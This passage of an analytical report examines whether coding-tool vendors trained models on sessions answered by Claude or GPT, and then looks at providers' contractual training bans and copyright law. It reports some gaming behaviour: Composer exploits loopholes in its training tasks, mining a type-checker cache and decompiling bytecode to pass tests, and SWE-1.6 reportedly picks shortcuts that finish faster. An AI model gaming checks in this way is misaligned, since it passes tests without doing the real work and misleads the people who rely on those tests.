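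Cursor's method provides the teacher's probabilities and hints about the student's own mistakes, both of which Claude's logs lack. The method does not require another company's model, so the word "distillation" in a vendor's technical notes does not show that the vendor copied a provider. Cursor does not disclose who or what writes the hints. If a rented model wrote them, it would influence Composer's behaviour, but Composer would not be learning to reproduce its text.

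Composer 2.5 also trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. For one type of task, an agent receives a codebase with many tests and deletes a feature while keeping the rest working. Composer then has to rebuild the feature, and the tests check the result. Cursor does not name the model that deletes the features or identify the codebases.

The tasks had loopholes. In one case, Composer found a leftover cache from a Python type checker and worked out its format to recover the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a missing API. Composer didn't need examples from a teacher model to learn these tricks, because reinforcement learning rewards any solution that passes the tests.

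Self-generated hints, harder tasks and more training could explain Composer 2.5's improvement over Composer 2, even if Cursor used no Claude or GPT sessions. But Cursor also describes an improved method for continued pretraining, again without naming the data sources.

### Grok 4.5 and the trillions of tokens

Before SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, the two companies trained Cursor's next model, Grok 4.5, together. SpaceX's AI unit, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), makes the Grok models. The Information reported in *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor* that SpaceX completed the $60 billion purchase in August 2026.

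Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* contains the clearest statement in any of these documents that agent logs went into a model. Training included "trillions of tokens of Cursor data", which let the model learn from existing software and from "developer-agent interactions". Cursor adds that the data captures "how agents interact with their environments". These phrases describe the agent's tool calls and their results as well as the developer's requests.

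Cursor's "trillions" of tokens means at least two trillion, about fifty times the roughly 39 billion tokens in the million or so trajectories that Singhal and colleagues used at NVIDIA. Much of Cursor's data may be users' code rather than agent activity, and Cursor gives no breakdown. If a tenth of the two trillion tokens came from agent sessions, that would be about five million sessions of the average length in NVIDIA's collection.

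SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) mentions the Cursor data in a footnote, as "supplemental training using anonymized Cursor workflow data". Most of the card reports test scores. Its short account of training lists public data, internally generated data and other data that SpaceXAI had secured the rights to, followed by midtraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anonymising the payment session would protect the developer and the employer by removing names or passwords, but it would leave Claude's twelve steps intact.

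Neither company says whether it removed or kept sessions that Claude or GPT had answered. Removing them would have been technically simple, since providers' replies include the model's name. Such sessions were probably available. Cursor ran on other companies' models for years and released its first Composer model only in late 2025, so older agent sessions must have come mostly from those companies' models. Apart from Privacy Mode, Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* makes no exception for sessions answered by a particular provider's model.

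The proportion of the training data that came from Claude and GPT sessions is even less certain, because neither Cursor nor SpaceXAI says in these documents what share of Cursor's traffic went to each model. More than half of the logged sessions on GitHub's cloud service ran on Claude, but Cursor's users can choose its cheaper in-house model, Composer, so Cursor's mix could be quite different. Cursor could also have limited the training data to Composer's sessions, or its contracts with providers could have required it to filter the data.

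On the evidence so far, Grok 4.5 was more likely than not trained on some sessions answered by Claude or GPT. The description of the data covers agents' behaviour in general, and a company that had removed its competitors' outputs would have had an obvious reason to say so. This inference rests on the lack of such an announcement, and a clear statement from Cursor could overturn it.

Cursor reports that an earlier snapshot of its own codebase was accidentally included in Grok 4.5's training data. The snapshot gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, so Cursor left that benchmark out of the announcement. It says the exact effect is unclear and that it has removed the data for future models. Cursor's own code should have been among the easiest material to recognise, so a filter for Claude sessions, if there was one, might also have missed some.

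Grok 4.5 was also trained with reinforcement learning, on problems that Cursor made hard enough for "even frontier models" to fail. Someone presumably tested frontier models on these problems, but Cursor does not name the models. Choosing problems that a competitor's model fails passes on very little of that model's behaviour, because the new model never trains on the competitor's successful attempts. Engineers specified each problem and how to check a solution, and large groups of agents then built and tested the environments. Cursor says it used its previous model to speed up the work, but does not say whether every agent ran on that model.

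### The European summaries

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to publish a summary of the training data on a standard form. The first version for Grok 4.5 is xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), from July. The company updated it in August for Grok 4.6, under its new name, as SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). The wording changed in three relevant places:

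| Subject | Version of 8 July | Version of 12 August |
|---|---|---|
| Data from Cursor | No mention | "anonymized Cursor workflow data", for the additional training of Grok 4.6 |
| Released models that generated synthetic data | The company's own, "including Grok" | The company's own, "including Grok 4.3" |
| Other models that generated synthetic data | "a combination of internal models" | "other models", without names |

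The July version of the European summary omits the Cursor data, although the model card of 14 July mentions it. The August version includes it, but only for the step from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6. Neither version shows that Cursor data also went into Grok 4.5.

The last row is harder to interpret because "other models" may simply mean unreleased versions of Grok. The form's question covers other models "including provider's own AI model(s) not available on the market". But the new text omits the word "internal", and SpaceXAI now lists coding and safety among the subjects for which these models may write examples. The new text is consistent with SpaceXAI using another company's model but doesn't establish that it did.

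The form itself also fails to cover indirect distillation. One question is whether the company, or someone acting for it, created synthetic data "to train the model". Claude's reply to a Cursor user does not fit that description, because Claude produced it to fix the user's code. Other questions cover user data, including which products it came from, but not which company's model answered the users. A vendor could therefore fill in the whole form truthfully without revealing that it had trained on Claude's sessions.

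### Grok 4.6

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) again lists supplemental training on anonymised Cursor workflow data. This stage ran longer than for Grok 4.5 and used data from as late as June 2026. It also included model-generated text on reasoning and advanced technical subjects, but SpaceXAI does not name the model that generated it.

The card is clearer about supervised fine-tuning. It says SpaceXAI's own Grok 4.5 models generated trajectories in several harnesses, covering science, software engineering and office work, and that automated checks screened out "problematic traces".

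Even so, other companies' models may have had an indirect influence. If Grok 4.5 picked up habits from Claude through Cursor's logs, some of them would appear in its trajectories, and Grok 4.6 would learn them by training on those trajectories. A company can accurately say that its own model was the teacher in such a case, even though some of the behaviour came from another company's model.

### An internal investigation at Cursor

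In October 2026, The Information reported in *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* that Cursor engineers had discovered "a potential problem" in the weeks before SpaceX's AI unit introduced Grok Bot, a personal AI agent, in August. Cursor was developing Grok Bot at the time, while SpaceX was still buying the company.

The account shows that Cursor's staff investigated whether confidential data had reached SpaceX, but the headline does not establish that it had.

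Confidentiality is also a separate issue from distillation. A confidential document that a customer wrote by hand may contain no model output, and a session from a public project, which contains no trade secrets, may consist largely of Claude's work. Even if Cursor's staff found that no confidential data had moved, that would not show whether Grok had trained on Claude's replies.

### Windsurf's SWE-1 family

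Windsurf, which makes a code editor with an agent called Cascade, introduced three of its own models in May 2025, a few months before the AI company Cognition bought it. Cognition now hosts the announcement, *SWE-1* (2025), on its site. Windsurf said that the largest model, SWE-1, was roughly as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet at reasoning about tool calls and cheaper to serve. Windsurf did not name a base model.

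Windsurf said its heavily used editor made SWE-1 possible. The editor keeps what the company calls a shared timeline, which records the developer's and the agent's actions in one sequence, including edits, terminal commands and errors. Windsurf built a new data model around this timeline and developed a training recipe for long tasks and half-finished work. The company could see which steps a model completed alone and where users had to step in, and said this was how it built SWE-1 so quickly.

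In the same announcement, Windsurf wrote that Claude models had always been the most used in Cascade, so many of the steps it studied must have been Claude's. Claude's successes and failures probably helped Windsurf decide what SWE-1 should learn. Windsurf did not say whether it also used the text of those sessions as training data. A team can learn from its logs, for example, that models struggle with half-finished refactoring, and then write its own exercises on that.

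Windsurf's tests also depended on real use. One started in the middle of an existing Cascade session and scored how well a model handled the user's next request. Another gave some users a particular model without telling them which, and counted the lines of code they accepted and kept. Windsurf admitted that SWE-1 was "built and overfit to" the kinds of interactions its users had with Cascade. This suggests that the training data closely resembled Cascade sessions, but it doesn't show who or what wrote that data.

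For later models, Cognition's published accounts focus on reinforcement learning. Its *Introducing SWE-1.5* (2025) describes a model with hundreds of billions of parameters that runs at up to 950 tokens per second. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Cognition as saying that it matched the training environments to those of Devin, its own coding agent. He notes the similarity to Cursor, which trained its first Composer model in hundreds of thousands of simulated coding environments.

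Baronio, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* that SWE-1.6 starts from the same pretrained model as SWE-1.5, which they do not name. For reinforcement learning, they had about a hundred times more computing power than before and used many more environments. The preview scored 11% higher than SWE-1.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks. They checked that no repository appeared in both the training tasks and the test. They thank contractors for work on data and tools but do not mention user sessions as training data.

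SWE-1.6 reportedly overthinks, checks its work too often and prefers complicated terminal commands to its search tools because the commands let it finish faster. A developer then has to approve a command every 10 to 20 seconds. These side effects look like products of the model's own practice, plausibly because training rewarded solutions without accounting for the user's patience, and can be explained without a teacher model.

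Arena mode in Cognition's Windsurf measures which models developers prefer on real coding tasks, without showing them which model is which. Baronio and colleagues present it as a way to evaluate models. The developers' choices could also serve as preference pairs for training a reward model, with many of the answers coming from other companies' models, but Cognition has not said that it uses them in training.

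Cognition has since trained SWE-1.7. ZenML's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for AI Coding Agents* summarizes a talk by Cognition's research lead. It describes SWE-1.7 as the latest of four increasingly ambitious training runs and attributes the model's strength to careful reinforcement learning.

### GitHub Copilot and Microsoft's models

GitHub's policy gives it broad permission to train on Copilot sessions. Microsoft's account of what it has actually used is much narrower.

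Individual users who do not opt out grant a training licence to GitHub and its affiliates, including Microsoft, according to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). The licence covers prompts and code that a developer sends to Copilot from a private project, but not files that are only stored in that project. Before extending the programme to customers, GitHub trained on interaction data from Microsoft's employees, and it reports that users accepted more of the resulting suggestions in several programming languages.

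GitHub's terms of service make no exception for outputs from other companies' models. In 2026, GitHub's Copilot model list included ten Claude, nine GPT and four Gemini models. It also included Raptor mini, which Microsoft made by fine-tuning an OpenAI model, so a Copilot model can be based on a provider's model without any distillation.

The same page includes promises by OpenAI, Google and Amazon not to train on Copilot customers' data, and GitHub has similar agreements with the companies that host Claude. GitHub's terms also forbid it from passing users' data to outside model providers for their own training. There is no matching promise that GitHub will not train on the replies from the providers' models. A user's licence covers only what that user allows GitHub to do, and GitHub's contracts with the providers may set other limits.

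Microsoft released MAI-Code-1-Flash, its first in-house coding model for Copilot, in June 2026. Microsoft says in *Introducing MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) that it trained the model "without distillation from third-party models". According to the *MAI-Code-1-Flash model card* (2026), training included about 2 million synthetic agentic tasks, followed by reinforcement learning in more than 150,000 environments, using Copilot's real harness. The model resolved 71.6% of SWE-bench Verified, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, resolved 66.6% in the same harness. If Microsoft's account is right, a vendor can build a useful coding model without training on sessions from its suppliers' models.

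Its successor, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, does use Copilot logs. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash* (2026), on the same European form that SpaceXAI filled in, is far more specific about them:

- The data comes from individual Copilot users who did not opt out, starting on the day the new policy took effect.
- Microsoft took only prompts and their associated context.
- It filtered out tool-use traces, images, identifying information and safety-sensitive content.
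- The prompts served as starting points for reinforcement learning, and Microsoft also used them to train an internal reward model.
- The new model wrote its own answers, and Microsoft did not use logged responses as targets for supervised fine-tuning.

If the payment session had taken place in Copilot, Microsoft could have kept the developer's request and discarded what Claude did. Microsoft is the only one of these companies to state plainly that it made this distinction.

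The context of a developer's second request normally includes the model's reply to the first. Microsoft removed tool-use traces, but its wording leaves open whether it kept earlier messages such as Claude's report in step 12. The new model may therefore have received some of Claude's text as context without being trained to reproduce it, as happens with masked entries in fine-tuning. Microsoft also does not specify what generated the answers that the reward model scored. Its own models most likely did, since Microsoft took only prompts and context from the logs.

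Microsoft also says it used no publicly available general-purpose model to create synthetic outputs "for direct training". It says the synthetic coding data came from internal models and from judge models that are not on the market. The training data also includes public GitHub repositories, and some datasets were collected as late as July 2026. Microsoft cannot give the same assurance about agent-written code in those repositories.

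According to Microsoft's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash*, the new model is already in production in Copilot and costs a quarter as much as the June version. This gives GitHub a reason to send more work to Microsoft's cheaper in-house models, and over time more of its logs will then contain those models' outputs.

### The disclosures side by side

| Model | Stated | Reasonable inference | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
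| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 base; mostly code; reinforcement learning on its own attempts | Usage logs influenced the choice of tasks | Sources of the code, the fine-tuning examples and the tasks |
| Composer 2.5 | Same base; the model with a hint as teacher; 25 times as many synthetic tasks | Its gains need no outside teacher | Author of the hints; models that built the tasks |
| Grok 4.5 | Trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including agent interactions | Some sessions answered by Claude or GPT were probably among them | Any filter by model; each model's share |
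| Grok 4.6 | More Cursor data; fine-tuning trajectories from Grok 4.5 | Habits from Cursor's logs could arrive at second hand | Identity of the "other models" |
| SWE-1 | Recipe built on the editor's timeline; Claude the most used in Cascade | Claude's sessions helped to set training goals | Base model; use of session text |
| SWE-1.6 | Same pretrained model as SWE-1.5; far more reinforcement learning | Most new behaviour comes from its own attempts | Any role for user sessions |
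| MAI-Code-1-Flash | No distillation from third-party models | Public code may include work by Claude and GPT | How much of it does |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | Copilot prompts and context only; no logged replies as fine-tuning targets | Earlier replies may remain in the context | Author of the answers that the reward model scored |

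## What providers' terms forbid and whether the ban binds

Microsoft trained MAI-Code-1.1-Flash on Copilot users' requests and left out the logged replies. The terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX all include a *training ban*, a clause that forbids customers to use the service or its outputs to train competing models. None of these bans mentions users' requests, so vendors have a reason to separate requests from replies. A vendor that teaches its model to imitate Claude's sessions almost certainly breaks Anthropic's standard terms. What Anthropic could win by suing is much less certain, and a company that obtained the same sessions second-hand may have no obligation to Anthropic.

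### How companies word the ban

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to companies that build products on Claude. Under clause D.4, a customer may not "access the Services to build a competing product or service", which includes training competing AI models. The customer also may not reverse engineer or duplicate the service, or help anyone else try to do any of this. Anthropic can approve exceptions.

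OpenAI's *Services Agreement* (May 2025) and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) have similar clauses. Grok's business terms are now in the name of SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), whose *Terms of Service* (2026) contain the broadest ban of the four. Vendors restrict their own users in the same way, including Cursor's maker, Anysphere, in its *Terms of Service* and Cognition in its *Enterprise Terms of Service*.

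| Company | Forbidden act | Models covered | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "access the Services" to build or train them | Competing ones | With Anthropic's approval |
| OpenAI | "use Output to develop" them | Competing ones | Classifiers kept in-house; fine-tuning through OpenAI |
| Google | "use the Services to develop" them | Competing ones | None stated |
| SpaceXSI | "use any Output to train" them | Any AI system | If an order form permits it |
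| Anysphere | Use the service or its suggestions to "develop or train" them | Competing ones | None stated |
| Cognition | Use the service or its output to train them | Any AI model | With written approval |

OpenAI issued a new version of its agreement dated 1 January 2026, so the current wording may differ in detail. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, shows that the new version still gives customers ownership of outputs.

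The wording of the bans matters for indirect distillation. OpenAI and SpaceXSI forbid using output to build rival models, whatever the customer's reason for requesting it. Anthropic forbids accessing Claude to build a rival, so a vendor that later trains on the payment session can argue that it accessed Claude only to fix a developer's test. That argument would be weak if the vendor was already training its own models when it sent the request, because it may have had both purposes. Anthropic could also rely on its ban on duplicating the service.

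Anthropic takes the wider view of what is forbidden. Its help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* lists "Using Outputs as training targets for models" as a prohibited use. The page also allows customers to train models that don't compete with Claude, such as sentiment classifiers, summarisers and search tools. Read literally, the page contradicts itself, since a sentiment classifier trained on Claude's labels also uses outputs as training targets. Anthropic presumably means to prohibit this only for competing models.

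The help page is not among the policies that Anthropic's commercial terms make part of the contract, but an arbitrator could still treat it as evidence of what Anthropic means. Courts often read an unclear clause against the company that wrote it, but Anthropic tries to exclude that rule by stating that neither side counts as the drafter.

The meaning of "competing" is also unclear in some cases. The terms allow customers to use Claude to power their own products, but read very literally, they could also bar Cursor from building on Claude, because its editor competes with Claude Code. A coding model that a vendor sells as a replacement for Claude is a much clearer case of competition.

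When Gemini bases an answer on Google Search results, customers may not "train on, or otherwise learn from" those results, even if the new model doesn't compete with Google's. Google's terms place no such broad ban on ordinary Gemini replies.

A vendor still has its logs after a contract ends. Anysphere lists its training ban among the clauses that survive termination, while Anthropic and OpenAI do not list theirs. Anthropic's terms also keep any provision in force if it must survive to fulfil its essential purpose, which would probably cover a training ban. OpenAI's 2025 agreement has no such clause, so a former customer could argue that it is free to train on old GPT sessions.

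Cursor introduced its ban in June 2025, a few months before it released its first Composer model (Schneider, 2025, *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*). Anysphere uses the same wording in an agreement for business customers.

### Who owns Claude's replies

When Claude replies in a Cursor session, Anthropic assigns its rights in the output to its customer Anysphere, the vendor of Cursor. Anysphere then assigns its own rights in the suggestions to the user. The developer or the developer's employer therefore owns Claude's replies from the payment session, and Anysphere has a copy. Anysphere promises not to train on that copy unless the user has explicitly agreed, so a vendor in this position needs permission from both the model provider and the user.

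Anthropic and OpenAI both assign customers their rights, "if any", in the outputs, because there may be no legal rights to assign. Anthropic makes the transfer depend on the customer's compliance with its terms, so a vendor that breaks the training ban might lose its claim to own the outputs. OpenAI's agreement has no such condition.

Owning the log does not free a developer from the ban, because an owner can promise not to use its property in a certain way. But a promise binds only the person who made it, so the developer's promise does not bind someone else who receives the log.

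### Five uses of the payment session

| Use | Does a ban cover it? | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor trains a coding model to imitate Claude's steps | Almost certainly | The vendor |
| The vendor trains a reward model on accepted and rejected edits | Arguable under most terms, yes under SpaceXSI's | The vendor |
| The vendor keeps only the developer's request | No | The vendor, by its promises to users |
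| The vendor builds tests from the session | Depends on how much of Claude's work they use | The vendor |
| The developer publishes the log | Probably not, unless the developer knows who will train on it | The developer, but usually no later recipient |

Training a model to imitate Claude's steps is the clearest breach, because the steps are the training targets and the finished model does the same work as Claude for the same developers. The legal position is the same if the session is one of a million used for continued pretraining, though the breach is harder to prove. A vendor that passes sessions to a partner for training also takes a risk, because Anthropic forbids supporting a third party's attempt to train a rival model.

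It is harder to tell how the terms classify accept and reject signals. The decision to keep the decimal arithmetic is the developer's, and no provider here defines such a decision as output. Anysphere might treat it as "Usage Data", which covers what the company learns about how people use its product. It may use such data for development without the consent it needs to train on content.

But training a reward model requires Claude's edit as well as the developer's verdict. OpenAI allows customers to train classifiers on its outputs if they don't distribute or sell the classifiers, and a reward model that stays in-house looks like a classifier. OpenAI could argue that the vendor built the reward model to train a competing model, so OpenAI's outputs still helped develop a competitor. Anthropic allows only classifiers that don't compete, which leads to much the same dispute. SpaceXSI forbids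 training any AI system on Grok's outputs, which leaves little room for dispute because a reward model is an AI system.

The developer's request is an input, and Anthropic and OpenAI both state that customers keep their rights in inputs. Training on a request also involves no use of Claude. The vendor must still respect its users' privacy settings and remove Claude's earlier replies from the context.

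Tests can contain a lot of Claude's work or none. If the shop's own programmers wrote the refund test, a vendor can use it to score its model without using anything Claude produced. If the vendor runs Claude's accepted fix to check that a new test works, it is using output while developing a competitor, and OpenAI's word "develop" is broad enough to cover this. The argument that the ban applies is stronger still if Claude wrote the test. SpaceXSI's ban on using output "to train" a model might not cover a test that only measures the finished model.

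A developer who posts a coding session online is not training a model. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which govern individual subscriptions such as Claude Pro, forbid helping another person use the service to develop competing products. This clause fits public posting badly, because someone who only downloads a log never uses the service. It fits better if the developer sells logs to a laboratory that has explained what it wants them for.

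Other companies' terms may give a publisher more cause for concern:

- Cursor's users promise not to "knowingly permit" anyone to train a competitor on its suggestions. A licence that allows every use comes close to that.
- Google makes customers responsible for how anyone they share generated content with uses it.
- Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* forbid customers to disclose output to third parties at all, though Google exempts a list of models on its cloud platform.
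- SpaceXSI forbids business customers to let any third party train on output. They must also impose equally protective terms on their own users.
- xAI's *Terms of Service* for consumers listed "distilling" the service among the forbidden acts, but limited the ban on using outputs to competing models and services.

The company that downloads the log has usually promised the provider nothing. A contract binds only the parties who agreed to it, a rule that lawyers call *privity*. According to Variant's *License to Distill*, a legal analysis from August 2026, Anthropic would find it very difficult to sue a buyer of resold outputs unless it could show that buyer and reseller had acted together. (Variant is an investment firm that welcomes distillation as a check on the largest laboratories, so it has an interest in the answer.)

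Even a company with its own OpenAI contract may not be bound by the ban when it receives another user's GPT sessions. OpenAI defines output as what its service produces from the customer's own input, and says that replies generated for other users are not the customer's output. A ban on using "Output" therefore does not obviously cover other people's sessions, including any GPT sessions in public collections such as AgentLogs and SWE-chat.

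### Negotiated contracts

A large vendor's contract may differ from the public terms. Anthropic accepts amendments that both sides have signed. In OpenAI's agreement, the order form takes priority over all the other documents. Later changes to the standard terms generally do not apply to an order form that both sides had already signed, so a vendor may be working under wording that OpenAI has since replaced. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also take priority over the main agreement if they conflict, but they contain no training ban.

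A negotiated contract can loosen or tighten the ban. For example, a vendor that brings in a lot of revenue might get permission to learn from accept and reject signals, or a provider might insist on audits or the deletion of old replies. Variant expects American laboratories to sell more through negotiated deals, partly because they can require business customers to pass restrictions on to their own users.

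Most of these contracts are secret. OpenAI's standard agreement forbids either side from making public statements about their relationship without written permission. A vendor that appears to break the public ban may therefore have an exemption it cannot disclose, and another may have promised far more than the public terms require. OpenAI supplied Cursor under a custom contract, so its public agreement is not enough to establish what Cursor was allowed to do with GPT's replies.

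### Copyright and the ROSS ruling

Copyright would help a provider most against companies that obtained its outputs second-hand, because it applies even to those who never agreed to the provider's terms. But US copyright requires human authorship. Variant notes that the Copyright Office has repeatedly refused to treat AI-generated content as copyrightable in itself, and that Anthropic has assigned away any rights it might have had.

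Legal scholars Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo argue that the person who builds a machine, or the person who asks it for something, is often involved enough to count as the author of its output. Even on their view, the developer could be the author of the payment fix.

A provider might instead claim copyright in the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and call every output an adaptation of them. Variant expects this claim to fail too, because a training process sets the weights without a human author, and copyright does not cover a process or a method of operation.

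Much of the copyrighted work in a session log belongs to people other than the provider. The shop's programmers may have written most of the code that Claude read, and OpenAI warns that code from its models may be subject to third-party licences, including open-source ones. A vendor that trains on logs may therefore face stronger copyright claims from software authors than from the provider.

If a provider did have a copyright, the vendor would probably plead *fair use*, the American rule that permits some copying without permission. A recent ruling would make that defence harder. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, trained a legal search tool on headnotes (short summaries of the legal points in a case) from Westlaw, a rival service owned by Thomson Reuters. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that this was not fair use, according to *Where US Courts Stand on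 AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026).

The parallel with coding tools is plain enough, as ROSS used a competitor's material to build a substitute for the competitor's product. But the ruling is of limited use to Anthropic or OpenAI:

- People wrote the headnotes, so Thomson Reuters had a far better claim to copyright than a provider has in Claude's or GPT's replies.
- The court distinguished ROSS's search tool from generative AI.
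- The decision concerns copyright and does not settle whether a contractual training ban is valid.
- It binds federal courts in only a few eastern states, while Anthropic and OpenAI choose California law for their American customers.

Two California judges found fair use in cases against AI companies in June 2025, though one of them warned that copying for AI training will often be illegal. A provider that sued a vendor would also have to avoid undermining its own defence. Anthropic has argued that training on books is fair use, and authors could use any argument it made against a vendor in their next lawsuit against it.

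### Whether copyright law displaces the ban

Without a copyright, the provider would rely on a breach of contract claim. The vendor could answer that this is really a copyright claim. Under a doctrine called *preemption*, federal copyright law displaces state-law claims that protect equivalent rights, and contract claims arise under state law. This can happen even when the material has no copyright, because the test depends on the claim's subject matter. Preemption would help the vendor by leaving the provider with copyright law, where its case is weakest.

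Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley raised similar doubts in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), the law review article on which Variant bases its framework. They argue that copyright mostly does not cover model weights or outputs, and that enforcing such terms could give companies copyright-like protection where none should exist.

One of the two ways courts apply preemption is *express preemption*, in which a court asks whether the contract claim has an extra element that a copyright claim lacks. Most courts count the promise as that element, because the provider must prove that this particular defendant agreed to something. Guy Rub, a law professor, reviewed four decades of decisions in 2017 and found that the vast majority of the disputed contracts were commercially reasonable and posed no real threat to copyright policy. His study predates Henderson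 and Lemley's article, but it is the best answer to their article among the sources Variant cites.

Under *conflict preemption*, a court can reject a claim that would defeat the purposes of copyright law, even if the claim has an extra element. A federal judge in California did this in 2024, after the social network X sued the data company Bright Data for scraping posts. X did not own the posts, but it was using its standard terms to exclude others as an owner would. The judge thought enforcing those terms would let X "entrench its own private copyright system". The companies settled before any appeal.

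Anthropic is in a similar position to X, because it gives up its rights in outputs and then restricts training on them through terms it offers to everyone. But the judge distinguished such terms from contracts that sophisticated parties negotiate as equals. A vendor that buys millions of replies under a signed agreement is much closer to that description than someone scraping a public website. Conflict preemption is therefore a weaker defence for a large vendor than for a small customer who clicked "I agree".

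Anthropic has itself argued the vendor's side of this question. When Reddit sued it for scraping its site in breach of its user agreement, Anthropic replied that Reddit's claims were really copyright claims. In March 2026 a federal court disagreed, finding that each claim had an element beyond those of a copyright claim, and sent the case back to a state court, where Anthropic has raised preemption again. A vendor could cite these arguments against Anthropic. But the federal ruling would help any provider suing over a training ban, although it decided only which court should hear the case.

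Irish law governs Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts with European customers, so a defence based on the US Copyright Act would not apply directly.

### Trade secrets and anti-hacking law

A provider's weights and training methods are trade secrets, but the vendor never sees them. Anthropic would have to argue that outputs collected in bulk are a substitute for those secrets, and Variant knows of no court that has accepted this. In the closest precedent, an appeals court held in 2020 that using bots to collect millions of insurance quotes from a database could be an improper way to acquire a trade secret, even though anyone could query the database one quote at a time. A coding vendor's logs, by contrast, build up through ordinary paid use.

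Trade secret law also allows people to reverse engineer a product they acquired fairly. Contracts often forbid this, and most courts have enforced such clauses, though one appeals court refused to in 1988.

Anthropic's own terms also classify outputs as the *customer's* confidential information, so it would be awkward for Anthropic to call the same text its own secret. The reasoning that Anthropic returns only in encrypted form is a better candidate, because the company takes steps to hide it.

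The main federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is of little use against a vendor with a valid account, because the Supreme Court has held that misusing access you were given is not an offence under it. That would change if the provider revoked the vendor's access and the vendor came back through fake accounts, which resembles what Anthropic says the Chinese laboratories did.

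### What a provider could win

Suppose a vendor paid its provider $60 million in the past year, then trained a model on the provider's outputs and took $200 million of the provider's profits.

Anthropic's standard terms bar each side from recovering lost profits from the other and cap liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Anthropic therefore could not claim the $200 million. It would need to prove some other loss, perhaps the fee it would have charged for permission, and could recover at most $60 million. The terms do not specify when the 12 months end. If they end on the date of the claim, the cap would shrink as the vendor moved its users from Claude to its own model.

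OpenAI protects itself better. Its 2025 agreement allows claims for lost profits when a customer breaks the training ban. It caps the total at 12 months' payments, here $60 million, except in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A vendor that knowingly trained on GPT's replies might well fall under that exception, in which case OpenAI could claim the whole $200 million.

In either case, the provider would have to prove that the breach caused its loss. X's contract claim against Bright Data failed partly because the only damage the judge thought concrete enough came from copying, and copyright law displaced that part of the claim. A provider would also have to show that its outputs were in the training data.

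Both companies can ask a court to order a stop to the conduct, which might be worth more than damages. Most other disputes would go to arbitration, which is usually private. A provider and a vendor could therefore resolve what a training ban means without producing a ruling that anyone else could use.

Providers can also act without going to court. Anthropic may suspend a customer it reasonably believes is breaking the ban, and may end the contract without cause on 30 days' notice. For a vendor whose users want Claude, losing access is probably a greater threat than a lawsuit.

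### The competition-law objection

US law generally lets a company refuse to supply a rival. A company takes more legal risk if it supplies everyone on the condition that they don't use the product to compete, because that condition is an agreement that may restrain competition. Variant points to a case in which plaintiffs alleged that LinkedIn had given potential competitors access to its data interface only if they promised not to build rival products. In 2024 a California court allowed the monopolisation claims to proceed, though the judge remarked that the agreements might not contain such an outright promise. No court has yet decided whether conditions like this are illegal.

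A vendor that challenged a training ban would have to show that the ban harms competition across the whole market, not just the vendor's own business. That would be difficult against one provider among several, especially since vendors can build on open models, as Cursor did when it built Composer 2 on Kimi.

The vendor could answer that changing providers does not help much if they all impose the same ban, and Anthropic calls such restrictions "standard practice across the AI industry". Similar clauses do limit a vendor's choices, but they do not prove that the companies agreed on them. Winning in court might not help the vendor much either, because the provider could still decline to sell to it after the condition was struck out.

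### The dispute over fairness

Anthropic's first argument for the ban is that it spends a great deal on making Claude capable, and a customer that trains a rival on Claude's replies uses that investment to compete with it. The customer pays for an answer to one request, and the price does not include the cost of teaching another model to do the same work.

Critics reply that the vendor paid the price the provider set. They can add that a session contains the developer's code and corrections, which the provider did not supply. Variant argues more broadly that, without distillation, a few laboratories with a large head start will control the best models. The investment argument is convincing against imitation, because the student model learns what Claude contributed, but it is weak against a vendor that reuses only the developer's requests and reactions.

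Anthropic's second argument is about misuse. It warns that a model trained on Claude's outputs may lack Claude's safety controls, and that Anthropic cannot monitor how others use such a model. The ban fits this concern poorly, because clause D.4 covers a rival model however carefully it is supervised, but not a dangerous model that doesn't compete with Claude. Anthropic could answer that general-purpose models offer the most scope for misuse and are the most likely to compete. But its help page lists no safety conditions under which a customer could get permission, so the ban looks mainly commercial.

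Critics also accuse providers of hypocrisy, since they trained their own models on other people's books, websites and code, often without asking. Anthropic defended its training on books as fair use and a court agreed, though Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had used pirated copies. Anthropic's best reply is that a model copied from Claude is a substitute for Claude, while a chatbot does not replace the books it learned from in the same way. That reply is weaker against Reddit, which accuses Anthropic of ignoring a contractual limit much like the one Anthropic imposes on its own customers.

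Another objection is that customers should be free to use what they have paid for and own. Business customers do get something in return for the restriction. Anthropic promises not to train on their content, Google makes a similar promise to paying customers, and OpenAI trains on it only if the customer agrees. Individual subscribers get less in return. They too may not use Anthropic's service to train a competing model, but Anthropic may train on their sessions unless they opt out.

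Vendors have weak grounds to object to the providers' bans, because they impose similar ones on their own users. Cursor forbids its users to train a competing model on suggestions that Claude wrote, and Cognition requires business customers to get written approval before training any AI model on its output. SpaceXSI forbids customers to train any AI system on Grok's output unless an order form permits it, although Grok 4.5 was probably trained on coding sessions run on Claude and GPT.

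## How providers have cut off access

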